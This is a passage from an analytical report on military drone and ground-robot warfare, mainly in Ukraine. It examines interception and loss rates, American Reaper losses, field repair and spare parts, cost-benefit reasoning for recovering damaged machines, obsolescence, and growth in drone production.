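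In April 2026 Russia launched 6,583 long-range drones at civilian targets in Ukraine, and Ukraine intercepted 89 percent of them (Welsch, 2026, *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVI*). About one drone in ten got through, almost the same share as in the RUSI figure. But Welsch's figure is an average for all of Ukraine, while RUSI's describes the sites that Russia defends best.

Some drones also get past the defences without hitting a target. Welsch counts 722 drones that Ukraine failed to intercept in April but 595 targets hit, or 9 percent of launches. About 35 percent of the drones launched were decoys, meant mainly to distract the defenders and use up their ammunition. A decoy that draws a missile has therefore served its purpose, even though it counts as an interception. If armed drones made all the hits, about 14 percent of the armed drones succeeded.

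The share of Russian drones that get through changes quickly. *Russia's Drone Strikes Triple in Effectiveness, Ukrainian Officials Warn* (Petriv, 2025) cites Ukrainian Air Force officials for the first half of 2025. For December, the Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* counts 886 hits from 5,131 launches, or about 17 percent. Welsch's monitor, published with the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, gives a consistent interception rate of 81 percent for the same month.

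Estimates for Ukrainian drones vary just as much. In *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* (Trimble, 2026), Fire Point's chief executive, Iryna Terekh, says that about 70 percent of the company's FP-1s, one of Ukraine's main long-range drones, succeeded when the model entered service, but that the rate fell to 10 percent after Russian defences adapted. A manufacturer has little reason to invent so large a fall. An officer quoted in Defence Blog's *Cheap drones are beating Russia’s billion-dollar air defenses* (2026) says that 20 to 30 percent of long-range drones get past Russian defences. Unnamed sources in RBC-Ukraine's *More effective than Shaheds* (2026) say that 10 to 12 percent hit their assigned targets.

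| Drones | Period | Share | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | January–March 2025 | 5% | Reached targets (Petriv) |
| Russian | April–June 2025 | 15% | Reached targets (Petriv) |
| Russian | December 2025 | 17% | Hits per launch (Institute for Science and International Security) |
| Russian | April 2026 | 9% | Targets hit per launch (Welsch) |
| Ukrainian | 2025 | 7–10% | Reached well-defended targets (RUSI) |
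| Ukrainian FP-1 | June 2026 | 10% | Success, not defined further (Trimble) |
| Ukrainian | June 2026 | 20–30% | Got past air defences (Defence Blog) |
| Ukrainian | June 2026 | 10–12% | Hit assigned targets (RBC-Ukraine) |

The Ukrainian figures may all be right. Ukraine often picks weakly defended targets, so its average results should be better than its results against the strongest defences. Some drones that get past the defences still miss. RBC-Ukraine's sources also say that only 3 to 5 percent of Russian Shaheds get through, which is hard to reconcile with Welsch's data.

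These measures are easy to mix up. A Defence Blog article takes Russia's claim to have intercepted 8,973 Ukrainian drones in May 2026 and counts 20 to 30 percent of them, or 1,800 to 2,700, as strikes. But intercepted drones did not get through, so the percentage should apply to all drones launched. If Russia's claim were accurate and 20 to 30 percent of all drones got through, Ukraine must have launched between 11,200 and 12,800, of which about 2,200 to 3,800 got through. Russia probably exaggerates its interceptions, so even the corrected numbers are doubtful.

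The attacks can be useful even when few drones reach their targets. Heavily defended targets often require more than 100 drones on a single line of approach, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. The drones exhaust the defences, and then cruise missiles or larger drones make the main attack. Russia has been firing some short-range missiles faster than it can make them. Plichta, in *Precise mass in action*, studied Ukraine's campaign from June 2022 to January 2025 and concluded that it severely harmed Russia even though air defences could shoot the drones down.

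RUSI was more pessimistic about the campaign in late 2025, but launches have since increased. Ukraine launched just over 3,000 long-range drones in July 2025 and about 7,000 in March 2026. If 10 percent arrived in both months, the number arriving would have risen from about 300 to 700. Defence Blog cites a Reuters report from that spring that nearly all the major refineries in central Russia had stopped or reduced production.

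### Ground robots

There is much less evidence on ground robots. The brigade that reported losing two to five a day may have a high or low loss rate, because Bidochko does not say how many missions it ran. Five losses in ten missions would soon leave a brigade without robots, while five in a hundred would be better than the likely national average.

A Ukrainian officer quoted by the Lowy Institute said that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five, because of Russian drones and rough terrain. The share of missions that end in the loss of the robot is presumably lower, since some of those robots would have turned back or waited for rescue. If every failure were a permanent loss, the average robot would last 1.25 missions, and a run like the Termit's 18 trips in a month would be almost impossible. The officer's figure also applies only to some conditions,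 whereas the previous section's rough estimate of permanent losses, 7 to 17 percent of missions, is national.

Even the low end of that range is above the 2 to 4 percent estimated for bombers and Mavics, partly because ground robots spend so long within the enemy's reach. In March 2026, commanders sent a Bizon robot to fetch a wounded soldier near Pokrovsk because they thought the route too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle. It took 12 hours to travel about 12 km each way. According to Jajcay, an FPV team in good conditions can strike about 15 minutes after a request. So one team with enough drones could have attacked the Bizon dozens of times if it had kept the robot in sight.

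FPVs can be deadly to robots even if most of them miss, because several may attack the same robot. If each has a 30 percent chance of hitting, a robot that attracts five of them escapes untouched only about one time in six. A robot can sometimes survive a hit, however. The Bizon briefly lost contact with its operator after an FPV struck it, but still brought the soldier out alive.

Mines usually immobilize a robot rather than destroy it, which leaves it a stationary target for the enemy. Terrain can also immobilize a robot. Ground robots have to cross craters, clay, undergrowth and ruins that drones fly over, and a model that did well on a test range often first encounters the worst ground in combat. Bidochko notes that armour is an imperfect solution because it makes the robot heavier, more expensive and easier to see with a thermal camera. Ukraine has mostly preferred lighter robots that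 it can replace quickly.

A lost video link can strand an undamaged ground robot. Even without jamming, Starlink often cannot send enough data for continuous video from an armed ground robot. If the video cuts out while the robot is on an open road or at the edge of a crater, the operator may be unable to move it before a drone hits it. Photographs of the wreck show the drone damage but not the lost link, so counts based on them probably overstate the share of robots lost to weapons and understate the share lost to communications failures.

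### The 2020 war in Nagorno-Karabakh

Recorded drone losses were far lower in the six-week war between Azerbaijan and Armenia in 2020. Oryx (2020), a blog that counts equipment losses from photographs and video, lists four drones lost by each side. Two of Azerbaijan's were Bayraktar TB2s, Turkish-made armed drones that return to base after a strike. According to the list, TB2s destroyed hundreds of Armenian vehicles and guns, including 16 Osa air-defence systems.

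Oryx warns that the real totals are higher, because it counts only losses with photographic or video evidence. According to the Armenian magazine EVN Report, Armenia claimed in October 2020 to have shot down about ten TB2s, but it released photographs of downed TB2s on only three occasions. A wreck behind enemy lines may never be photographed, and a government at war can easily exaggerate, so the true number could be anywhere between two and ten.

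The list also leaves out loitering munitions, which circle over an area and then dive into a target, and are destroyed when they hit it. Azerbaijan used them widely. It also sent old An-2 biplanes without crews toward Armenian lines as bait, so that air-defence units would reveal their positions by firing. Oryx found 11 An-2 wrecks but left them out of Azerbaijan's total. Including them would raise its losses of uncrewed aircraft from four to 15.

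The TB2's success depended on Armenia's weak defences. Two TB2s were lost, but no sortie totals are available to calculate a loss rate. Similar American drones have since faced stronger opposition.

### American Reapers over Yemen and Iran

Yemen's Iran-backed Houthi movement shot down seven MQ-9 Reaper drones in less than six weeks in spring 2025, three of them in the final week. Together they were worth more than $200 million, according to Associated Press' *Houthi rebels have shot down 7 US Reaper drones worth $200 million* (2025). The Reaper flies slowly, and often low enough for ground-based missiles to reach.

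The United States lost far more Reaper drones in the war it began against Iran on 28 February 2026. In mid-March, officials confirmed more than a dozen losses to ABC News (*More than a dozen $16M Reaper drones have been destroyed*, 2026). Iranian missiles brought down some of them, and incoming fire destroyed others on the ground. A report on 9 April put the number at 24, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Congressional Research Service says 42 U.S. aircraft were lost or damaged*. By August the total was at least 45, according to three officials quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026). A fourth official said some had crashed after the control link failed rather than being shot down.

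The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, also gives the figure of 45, but this is not independent confirmation because the figure came from a 13 August news report that cited three officials. The paper lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged, of which 49 were uncrewed: the 45 Reapers, three MQ-1s and one MQ-4C Triton naval surveillance drone, which crashed in an accident.

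None of these sources gives the number of flights the Reapers made, so their loss rate per mission is unknown. It may be lower than the total suggests, because Reapers made far more strikes on Iran than any other aircraft, according to the head of the Air Force (EurAsian Times, 2026). Losses slowed after the ceasefire in April. The first 24 Reapers were lost in about 40 days, and the next 21 in about four months.

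Large drones also crash in peacetime. Air Force records show 12 Reapers lost in accidents since 2021, according to Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force’s Reaper fleet*. Investigators blamed pilots for some and mechanical failures for others, including a propeller that came off over the Mediterranean. Another Reaper's engine failed 19 hours into its first flight after an engine change, according to a U.S. Air Force accident report. The Air Force valued that aircraft at $23.6 million.

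Safety offices normally measure accidents per 100,000 flight hours. Task & Purpose does not give flight hours, but 12 losses in a little over five years is about 1 percent a year of the 230 Reapers the Air Force had in 2024. In the Iran war, the American military lost about a quarter of its Reapers in less than six months, an annual rate roughly 50 times as high.

### Why 45 Reapers can matter more than 37,000 FPVs

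Price explains part of the difference. Jajcay estimates that an FPV sortie costs about $500 in equipment, so the 37,054 FPVs that the Unmanned Systems Forces expended in January 2026 would have cost about $19 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer puts a single Reaper at $30 million to $50 million, depending on its sensors and weapons. Other published values go as low as $13 million, and at that price the month's FPVs would have cost about as much as one and a half Reapers. At $30 million each, the 45 lost Reapers would have cost as much as 2.7 million FPVs, close to the number Ukraine made in 2025.

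How quickly losses can be replaced matters even more. If Ukraine builds three million FPVs a year, it makes 37,000 in less than five days. The Air Force ended production of its version of the Reaper in 2020 and receives no new ones, so every loss permanently shrinks the fleet. A retired general who once oversaw Reaper pilots told Task & Purpose that there was no plan to replace all the aircraft shot down, and that no other type was ready to take over their work in several regions at once. A Reaper can stay in the air for more than 24 hours and carry several kinds of equipment. Thousands of small drones with much shorter ranges could not do the same job, even if they cost less in total.

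The Air Force had too few Reapers even before the war. Its stated minimum was 189 aircraft, and by May it had about 135, according to Defence Industry Europe (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that it had 165 when the fighting began, so it was 24 short before Iran destroyed any. The loss of about 30 aircraft by May more than doubled the shortage.

The same general still preferred losing Reapers to losing crewed aircraft. A Reaper has no crew aboard to rescue. When an F-15E went down over Iran, American forces destroyed four small helicopters and two MC-130J transports of their own during the rescue operation, and each transport cost more than $100 million. But this advantage lasts only while Reapers remain available, and the Air Force now wants a cheaper successor sooner. *USAF speed up Reaper replacement after heavy losses in Iran* (Novelly, 2026) reports a planned price of $10 million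 for the airframe, excluding sensors and other systems.

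## How are drones and ground robots repaired and updated?

In Ukraine, the people who repair a robot usually belong to the unit that uses it. Writing for the Modern War Institute, Rivero describes workshops of ten to twelve people inside brigades' drone battalions, so an operator can take a complaint about a radio straight to the person who will fix it. Technicians there modify new machines as they arrive, make parts on demand and adapt commercial munitions for drones to drop. Rivero says they fix machines in hours rather than weeks, but he gives no average. Repairs can take far longer when a part is missing.

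Some workshops resemble small factories. The Khartiia workshop that Zakharchenko visited makes its own frames and shafts, welds protective mesh onto the robots, and buys motors, batteries and electronics from outside, often from China. Its soldiers started with no training in the work. The National Guard now has a drone repair laboratory in each of its army units, according to 112.ua, and the chief technician of one drone unit was a bartender before the invasion.

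A workshop close to the front is also a target. Dignitas, a Ukrainian charity that builds mobile workshops, reports that Russia struck the workshop of the National Guard's Kara Dag brigade. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has approved a workshop called Nebokrai that fits in a metal container on a trailer and weighs 1.5 to 2.5 tons. The better-equipped version has a welding machine, a soldering station, a 3D printer and a meter for testing radio output.

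Rivero recommends a cheaper vehicle from the Lithuanian Riflemen's Union, a state-supported militia, for repairing ground robots within kilometres of the front. The vehicle costs about $36,000, carries two technicians and can operate for two days without outside support. TVP World's *Lithuania to send Ukraine van converted into mobile drone repair station* describes what is almost certainly the same vehicle, at €33,500, but mentions only aerial drones such as the Mavic. The van's tools would work on a ground robot's electronics, but probably not on a bent chassis. The Lithuanians had built three vans when the article appeared, and the head of the group's Ukraine programme said the Ukrainians wanted a hundred.

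In Iraq and Afghanistan, by contrast, American bomb-disposal teams sent broken Talon and PackBot robots back to their manufacturers in Massachusetts. Rivero considers this acceptable for a counterinsurgency but unworkable in a larger war. The queue formula given earlier shows why. If three robots break each day and each is away for 60 days, 180 are always in transit or in repair. A local workshop that returned each robot in one day would reduce that number to three.

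### Why ground robots need more repair

Most small drones that fail never reach a workshop. An FPV explodes or crashes, and a bomber that loses power over Russian positions falls where nobody can retrieve it. A ground robot that fails more often stops in place, intact enough to repair.

A ground robot also has a rougher journey, since it may push through mud for several hours, while a small quadcopter flies for well under one. A commander from the 108th Separate Assault Battalion, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *“Future of war” meets Ukraine’s black soil*, says that wet soil clogs the wheels and tracks, electronics overheat, and many models fail on their first mission. Mines and gunfire can destroy even a well-built motor or track.

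Soldiers told Euromaidan Press about unusual faults in foreign-made robots. Driving one robot could trip its safety cutoff. Antennas shook loose, and radio controls stopped working when a friendly drone flew nearby. A trial on smooth ground with few other radios around could easily miss all of these faults.

Robots that stay at the front need regular servicing even if nothing hits them. In late 2025, a Ukrainian robot with a machine gun held a position for 45 days, and RobotToday reports that it needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. No soldiers were stationed at the position, but the robot still depended on them for servicing about 22 times during the deployment.

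Manufacturers do some of the repairs and updates. The 25th Airborne Brigade's robot company reports problems directly to the manufacturers of its machines, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s 25th Airborne Brigade moves ground robots from testing to combat* (2026). Yuliia Trybushna of NUMO Robotics says in The Strategist's *Better to use (and lose) robots than soldiers* (2026) that her company runs a 24-hour service desk and can put a fix into new robots within days. She has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for a company a few hours' drive from its customers.

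### Spare parts and the "zoo"

Ukrainian soldiers call their mix of robot models a "zoo". The state's online marketplace offers about 33 models, but soldiers told Euromaidan Press that nearly 200 are in use. The head of Brave1's ground-robot department counts 550 models from about 270 manufacturers. That total probably includes many designs that few units have received, since Trybushna says only 20 to 25 companies produce at scale.

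Ivan Halenko, a Ukrainian officer, told The Strategist that robot models have different bolts, motors and power connectors. This seems to conflict with Bidochko, who writes that common standards have allowed more than 200 manufacturers to supply what increasingly works as a single fleet, but they may both be right about different things. The Delta software she describes lets commanders plan and track missions by many kinds of robot on one screen, but it doesn't make the robots' motors interchangeable.

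A unit has to keep far more spares when its robots use incompatible parts. Suppose a brigade needs ten replacement motors a month on average, and the failures are random. If all its robots use the same motor, a stock of 15 will last the month 95 percent of the time. If two models share the failures equally and each takes a different motor, the brigade needs ten of each, or 20 in all, for about the same protection. With ten such models, it needs four of each, or 40 in all.

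The commander of the Da Vinci Wolves battalion told Euromaidan Press that a unit with one or two suppliers is in trouble if a missile hits the factory or parts fail to arrive from China, while a unit with many suppliers faces "logistical hell". The 93rd Brigade compromises by using no more than ten models, and it uses two of them for most of its work. Going from one motor to two in the example above adds only five to the stock, so a second supplier gives protection against disruption for little extra stock, but an eighth or ninth is much harder to justify.

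The brigade's common control board solves only part of the problem, because the wheels, motors and batteries still differ.

Paperwork makes the shortages worse. The company that makes the Ravlyk robot says its customers find a spare battery harder to buy than a new robot, because the battery requires several layers of military permission. Units have asked the company to include a second battery in the standard package. The company also replaces wheels at its own expense, because this takes a week, while an official replacement takes a month.

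### When is a damaged machine worth recovering?

Once a machine is in the workshop, the decision is fairly simple. Repair makes sense if the parts and labour cost less than the repaired machine is worth. Fetching it from the contested zone is harder to judge, because the attempt can get people killed. A recovery is worthwhile if

s(V − C) > E + wL

Here s is the chance that the attempt brings back a machine the workshop can fix, V is the value of the repaired machine, and C is the cost of repair. E is the average cost of equipment lost in the attempt, and w is the expected number of people killed or seriously wounded. L is the value of equipment that the army would give up to avoid one such casualty. Armies rarely state L, but they imply a value for it whenever they decide to send a team or leave a robot behind.

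The table compares a $2,000 quadcopter with a ground robot that, according to CEPA, the manufacturer DevDroid sells for about $30,000. The quadcopter's value, the repair costs, the chances of success and an L of $1 million are illustrative assumptions.

| | Quadcopter | Ground robot |
|---|---|---|
| Value once repaired (V) | $2,000 | $30,000 |
| Cost of repair (C) | $300 | $6,000 |
| Chance of success (s) | 70% | 60% |
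| Average gain from an attempt | $1,190 | $14,400 |
| Highest acceptable risk of one casualty | 1 in 840 | 1 in 69 |

If three soldiers go out and each has a 1 percent chance of death or serious injury, w is 0.03 and the human cost is $30,000. That is twice the gain from saving the ground robot and 25 times the gain from saving the quadcopter, so the team should stay where it is. A different L would change the acceptable risks, but saving the ground robot would still justify about 12 times as much risk as saving the quadcopter.

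Another robot could go instead. UNITED24 Media reports that some versions of the ZMIY, a Ukrainian ground robot, can retrieve equipment. If the rescue robot costs $30,000 and has a 15 percent chance of permanent loss, E is $4,500, which makes it worth sending to recover the ground robot but not the quadcopter.

Ukrainian soldiers still walk out to free stranded robots, and they may be right to, because V can be much higher than the robot's price when no replacement is available. Suppose the robot would have made ten more supply trips before a new one arrived, and soldiers must otherwise make those trips on foot, each with a 0.3 percent chance of a casualty. The robot would have prevented 0.03 casualties on average, worth another $30,000. The average gain from recovery rises to $32,400, which makes sending the three soldiers just worthwhile. A reliable supply of new robots therefore protects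 mechanics and drivers as well as infantry, because they have less reason to risk their lives recovering old ones.

A fixed policy will sometimes be wrong. The 25th Airborne Brigade says of its robots, in a post quoted by Ukrinform, "We do not abandon our UGVs in the gray zone". That is sensible for a scarce robot on a quiet route. But a $5,500 robot like Khartiia's is worth less than a fifth as much as DevDroid's, and the brigade would do better to abandon it on a dangerous route. Waiting for fog or darkness can also lower w, as long as a Russian drone does not destroy the robot first.

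When the workshop is full, mechanics should first fix the machine that regains the most value per hour of work, even if it is the cheaper one. If the quadcopter takes an hour to repair and the ground robot takes 20, each hour of work restores $1,700 of value on the quadcopter but only $1,200 on the robot. The quadcopter should therefore go first, unless a unit urgently needs the robot.

### Machines that go out of date

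A drone can become useless in storage if the enemy starts jamming the frequencies its radio uses. In 2023, Ukrainian FPVs mostly used two radio bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. Molloy found that by 2025 the frequencies in use ran from 300–400 megahertz up to 1,200, a much wider range that Russia needs many more jammers to cover.

A drone built in 2023 and stored since then would still receive its commands in the older bands, which Russian forces have had the most time to learn to jam. New software may not be enough to change bands, because radio chips and antennas are designed for particular frequencies. A simple quarter-wavelength antenna is about 9 cm long at 868 megahertz and 25 cm at 300 megahertz. The pilot's transmitter also has to work on the same frequencies as the drone. Many units have also moved from analogue to digital video, so their pilots' goggles may not show an old drone's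 camera feed.

Such a drone could still work in places. Molloy also found that jammers along the front do not cover the whole range of frequencies. A design usually becomes worthless gradually, and it may fail in one sector while crews in the next still use it.

Evidence on how long a design stays current is indirect. One of Molloy's interviewees said the contest over reconnaissance and interceptor drones changes weekly. Makers of long-range drones need four to six weeks for a major modification, and FPVs change faster. Soldiers told Euromaidan Press that the best way to use a ground robot goes out of date in about six months.

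These intervals show how often people change a machine or method, but the old version may still work for some time after the new one appears. Fibre-optic control has lasted much longer. A Ukrainian radio specialist first documented it on Russian FPVs in March 2024, Ukrainians copied it within a week, and both sides still use it. One of Molloy's interviewees said radio-controlled FPVs are still relevant too, although their frequencies and video links have changed. An airframe may therefore stay useful for years if people keep replacing its electronics, while a particular radio setting may last only weeks.

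Obsolescence can go into the fleet model as a second kind of loss. Let u be the share of the fleet that becomes obsolete each day and that nobody updates. The army now loses qM robots on missions and uN through age, and the number of missions it can sustain each day becomes

M = D/(q + u/(A·m))

The new term depends on how often each robot runs a mission. In the earlier example, three deliveries a day and a permanent loss rate of 15 percent supported 20 missions a day. If robots last six months on average before they go out of date, u is about 0.56 percent a day. A fleet whose robots each run 0.6 missions a day can then sustain nearly 19 missions a day. If each robot runs only one mission every ten days, the fleet can sustain only 14 to 15, because more robots go out of date before the enemy destroys them.

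Ukraine avoids most of this waste because it uses drones quickly. At more than 200,000 drones a month, its forces would go through a reserve of 100,000 in two weeks. An army at peace might keep the same reserve for five years. That army would do better to store airframes and motors, which age slowly, and to buy radios and load software shortly before use. It would also need people who could install the radios quickly.

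Slow purchasing can make a machine obsolete before it reaches storage. In *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined the US Navy's largest uncrewed ship and submarine programmes. It concluded that fixing their requirements early had lengthened development, made the vessels less relevant on delivery and prevented them from changing as needs changed. Bidochko makes a similar complaint about the Pentagon, saying its system is suited to buying 40 of something over ten years rather than 4,000 of something that will be obsolete by spring.

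### Large drones and uncrewed ships

When a pump fails in mid-ocean, mechanics aboard a crewed ship can try to repair it, but an uncrewed ship has to carry on without the pump, switch to a spare or wait for help. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026), Congress has worried for years about whether the engines on uncrewed ships can survive ocean crossings. In 2025 the Navy merged its large and medium uncrewed ships into one programme, but the new vessels are still supposed to cross oceans and deploy for weeks.

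The Navy tests engines for uncrewed ships by running them for 720 hours, or 30 days, with no maintenance or human intervention. In December 2024, NAVSEA, the command that buys the Navy's ships, announced that another model had passed. Five teams had completed earlier tests. A pass shows that an engine can run for a month without maintenance, but it is weaker evidence of how often the engine would do so. An engine that broke down in three out of ten such runs would still pass a single test 70 percent of the time. An uncrewed ship also needs its generators, cooling, steering and sensors to keep working, and salt water and heavy seas are harder on them than a test stand.

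GAO's audit *Uncrewed Maritime Systems* (2022) examined the Navy's plan to spend $4.3 billion over five years on 21 uncrewed vessels. The plan left out the cost of operating and maintaining the vessels and the cost of their software and computing, which Navy officials expected to run into billions on its own. The officials said the vessels were too immature for them to estimate operating and maintenance costs. GAO accepted that early estimates would be rough, but argued that the Navy could not call the vessels affordable without any estimate.

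The same auditors noted that the Navy had earlier cut crews on ordinary ships and relied on automation to do some of their work. When the automated systems did not perform as intended, maintenance costs rose sharply and the Navy put more sailors back aboard. It cannot do that on a ship built without bunks, although it can send a repair team by boat or helicopter if the ship is close enough and the area is safe.

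Large drones return to base after each flight, so their maintenance is much more like that of crewed planes. The Air Force's RQ-4 Global Hawk, a high-altitude surveillance drone, was mission-capable 50 percent of the time in 2023 and 65 percent in fiscal 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Mission Capability Rates Reach Lowest Levels in Years*. The crewed F-35 fighter was available 50 percent of the time in fiscal 2024, according to a study quoted by Aviation Today (2026). Removing the pilot does not seem to have made the Global Hawk much easier or harder to keep flying, although the two aircraft are too different for a close comparison.

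Updates can cost more than repairs. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that the Navy declared its MQ-4C Triton surveillance drone ready for operations in August 2023, before a required round of operational tests and with known faults uncorrected, because it had decided the aircraft was useful despite them. The auditors warned that the faults "could prevent them from accomplishing missions", according to Breaking Defense. The Defense Post's *US Navy Deployed Triton Drones Early Despite Unresolved Issues* reports that by the time of the audit, the Navy had spent $83.1 million on bringing two Tritons up to the latest version. That is nearly $42 million per aircraft, about the price of a well-equipped new Reaper, and fixing the remaining faults will add to the cost.

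### Who may repair a robot?

Ukrainian soldiers open up almost any robot they receive, while American soldiers often need a contractor's representative to do it. Rivero wants the Army and Marine Corps to demand a "right to repair" when they buy ground robots, so that troops can fix and modify them in the field. He also wants some soldiers in each company to take short electronics courses and make repair their second speciality. He thinks the present system survives partly because maintenance contracts are profitable.

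Companies that resist repair rights usually have other arguments. Repair manuals and design files can help a competitor copy a product. A manufacturer may not want to be held responsible for an accident after a soldier has changed the wiring. It may also have set a low purchase price because it expected to earn money from servicing, in which case an army that insists on repair rights will pay more at the start.

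The safety argument is much stronger for a Reaper, which can crash into a town if badly repaired, than for a supply robot, which may fail to deliver a load of water. Armed robots fall somewhere in between, and a change to their targeting software may also require a new legal review. The worry about copying seems easier to settle by contract, since a soldier replacing a motor needs a manual, a part and perhaps a password, but rarely the full design.

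Leaving maintenance to manufacturers has not reliably kept parts in stock. F-35 squadrons have taken parts from other jets because Lockheed Martin's supply chain could not provide them, according to the study in Aviation Today. In 2016, by contrast, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Army's Management of Gray Eagle Spare Parts Needs Improvement* found excess and obsolete spares for the Gray Eagle, a large Army drone whose maker, General Atomics, managed parts under contract. The Army also could not move to a fixed-price contract because it had not obtained the actual prices of the parts. Without those prices, an army finds it hard to tell whether doing the work itself would be cheaper.

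The F-35 mechanics lacked parts, so a legal right to open the casing would not have helped them much. The same is true in Ukraine, where a brigade may design its own control board but still wait weeks for a wheel. To be useful, repair rights need to come with spares, or with permission and drawings to make them.

### Fighting far from home

Ukraine repairs its robots in its own country. Its manufacturers are usually within a day's drive of the front, its mechanics can buy ordinary tools and materials in nearby towns, and volunteers deliver equipment by van. A force sent overseas has to take much of this with it. Bidochko lists spares, repair teams, communications and the means to recover damaged robots. These take up space on ships and aircraft that is also needed for fuel, ammunition and the robots themselves.

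Units farther from their suppliers must stock more spare parts because deliveries take longer. A brigade that uses ten motors a month needs about five in stock if a new order arrives within a week, but 28 if delivery takes two months. The same calculation applies to batteries, tracks and radios. A unit can 3D-print some plastic replacements, but not motors or batteries.

A satellite link can deliver new software in minutes, but new radios and antennas have to go by air or sea. If a shipment of long-range drones takes six weeks to arrive, the manufacturer could make at least one major modification in that time, judging by Ukrainian practice. Mechanics at the destination would then need the tools, the parts and the right to make the change themselves.

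An American force at war with China also could not count on buying Chinese components, which Khartiia's workshop often uses because they are cheap. Unlike Ukraine, a rich army can choose a few models before the war and buy enough spares for all of them. But it would then depend heavily on those few designs, and on being able to change them once the enemy learned to stop them.

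## How quickly can production grow, and what limits it?

Seven Ukrainian companies built about 5,000 drones in 2022, according to Molloy. By July 2026, President Zelensky was saying that Ukraine makes ten million a year. Many figures lie between these two, and not all of them measure production, although people often compare them as if they did. Capacity is what factories could build if orders and parts kept arriving. A contract is an order, a delivery is a drone that has reached the army, and use means a crew has launched it. Governments also announce goals, some of which never become contracts.

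### FPV drones

The best-known figure for 2025, 4.5 million FPVs, was originally the number Ukraine hoped to buy that year through various channels, according to Tollast's *Drones* (2025), a study for RUSI that treats it as an indicator rather than a firm total. Molloy gives the same number as output, but the Institute for the Study of War's estimate of about three million is probably closer to what factories built. Ukraine used at least 2.4 million drones of all kinds that year, so building 4.5 million FPVs could have left around two million unused. That is hard to believe because the army was still short of some types, as Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) describes.

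Estimates that put Ukraine's FPV production in 2025 at three million put Russia's at about two million. Ukraine's General Staff says Russia plans to build more than seven million in 2026, three million more than in 2025, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*. That implies a higher Russian total for 2025, about four million. In January 2026 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said the two armies were using roughly the same number of drones at the front, which fits a Russian total between two and four million.

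More than 160 Ukrainian companies together have the capacity to build more than eight million FPVs in 2026, according to *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, 2026). In June, Zelensky forecast that Ukraine would build about ten million drones by the end of the year (Kostenko, 2026, *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість*). A month later, he said the country was producing drones at a rate of ten million a year and that the target was 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*).

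The closest thing to a figure for actual output is an estimate by Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, who told RBC-Ukraine in late November that Ukraine would make eight to nine million FPVs this year, not counting bombers, fixed-wing drones or interceptors. That is compatible with ten million drones of all kinds, but it is one person's estimate, and it is so close to the official capacity figure that he may partly be repeating it.

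Ukraine's defence ministry publishes ratios instead of totals. In October it said its procurement agency had already contracted for 54 percent more FPVs in 2026 than in all of 2025, and that deliveries had risen almost 3.7 times, according to Ukrinform's *Із початку року Міноборони законтрактувало на 300% більше БПЛА* (2026). Powers (2026) covers the same announcement under the headline *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, but the ministry was describing deliveries, not production, and a rise to 3.7 times the old level is an increase of 270 percent, not 370.

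The ratios still allow a rough check on Firsov's figure of eight to nine million. If the agency had contracted for all 4.5 million FPVs in 2025, its contracts by October 2026 would come to about 6.9 million. It probably contracted for fewer than 4.5 million, since that number covered other buyers too. But those buyers, mainly brigades and charities, will also have added to the total in 2026. Firsov's figure is therefore possible but looks a little high. Even six million would be twice the output of 2025.

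| FPV drones, Ukraine | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | 4.5 million purchased | 20 million a year, all drones, no date given |
| Capacity | no comparable figure | over 8 million a year |
| Contracts through the agency | not published | 54% above all of 2025 by October |
| Deliveries | not published | almost 3.7 times as many |
| Output | about 3 million | 8–9 million (Firsov) |
| Use | at least 2.4 million, all drones | no national total |

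Deliveries seem to have grown much faster than contracts. Factories may have spent the first months of 2026 filling orders from 2025, or the ministry may have compared different periods.

### Interceptors and ground robots

Production of newer types can grow even faster because it starts from almost nothing. Ukraine's forces received twice as many interceptor drones in the first four months of 2026 as in all of 2025, or six times as many per month, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Defense Forces Receive Twice as Many Interceptor Drones in 2026* (2026). Interceptors often use the same motors as other small drones, so a company can start making them quickly, but a shortage of motors would affect both.

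Published figures for ground robots rise from about 2,000 in 2024 to 15,000 in 2025, and Zelensky has ordered at least 50,000 for 2026. The contracts suggest a lower number for 2025. Shmyryov of Brave1 told Asia Times that the 25,000 robots due to be contracted in the first half of 2026 were twice the previous year's total, which implies 12,500 for 2025. *Ministry of Defence has procured more than 22,000 ground-based drones* (Bodnar, 2026) reports that 22,000 was almost double the 2025 total, which implies a little over 11,000. Donations and the brigades' own purchases could account for the other 2,500 to 4,000 robots, or some of the 15,000 may never have arrived.

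To reach 50,000 robots a year, manufacturers would have to raise output to 3.3 times its 2025 level. Output grew faster in 2025, to 7.5 times the previous year's level, but that meant adding only 13,000 robots, compared with the 35,000 needed now. Brigade workshops would also have many more robots to fit out.

### Does building more drones make them cheaper?

In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright observed that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about a fifth each time the total number built doubled. Workers get quicker, managers remove wasted steps, and larger orders justify better tools. Economists have since found similar patterns in many products and call the general rule Wright's law. If the first unit costs c₁, the nth costs

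c(n) = c₁ · n^(−b)

and each doubling of cumulative output lowers the cost by the share 1 − 2^(−b). A fall of 20 percent corresponds to a b of about 0.32.

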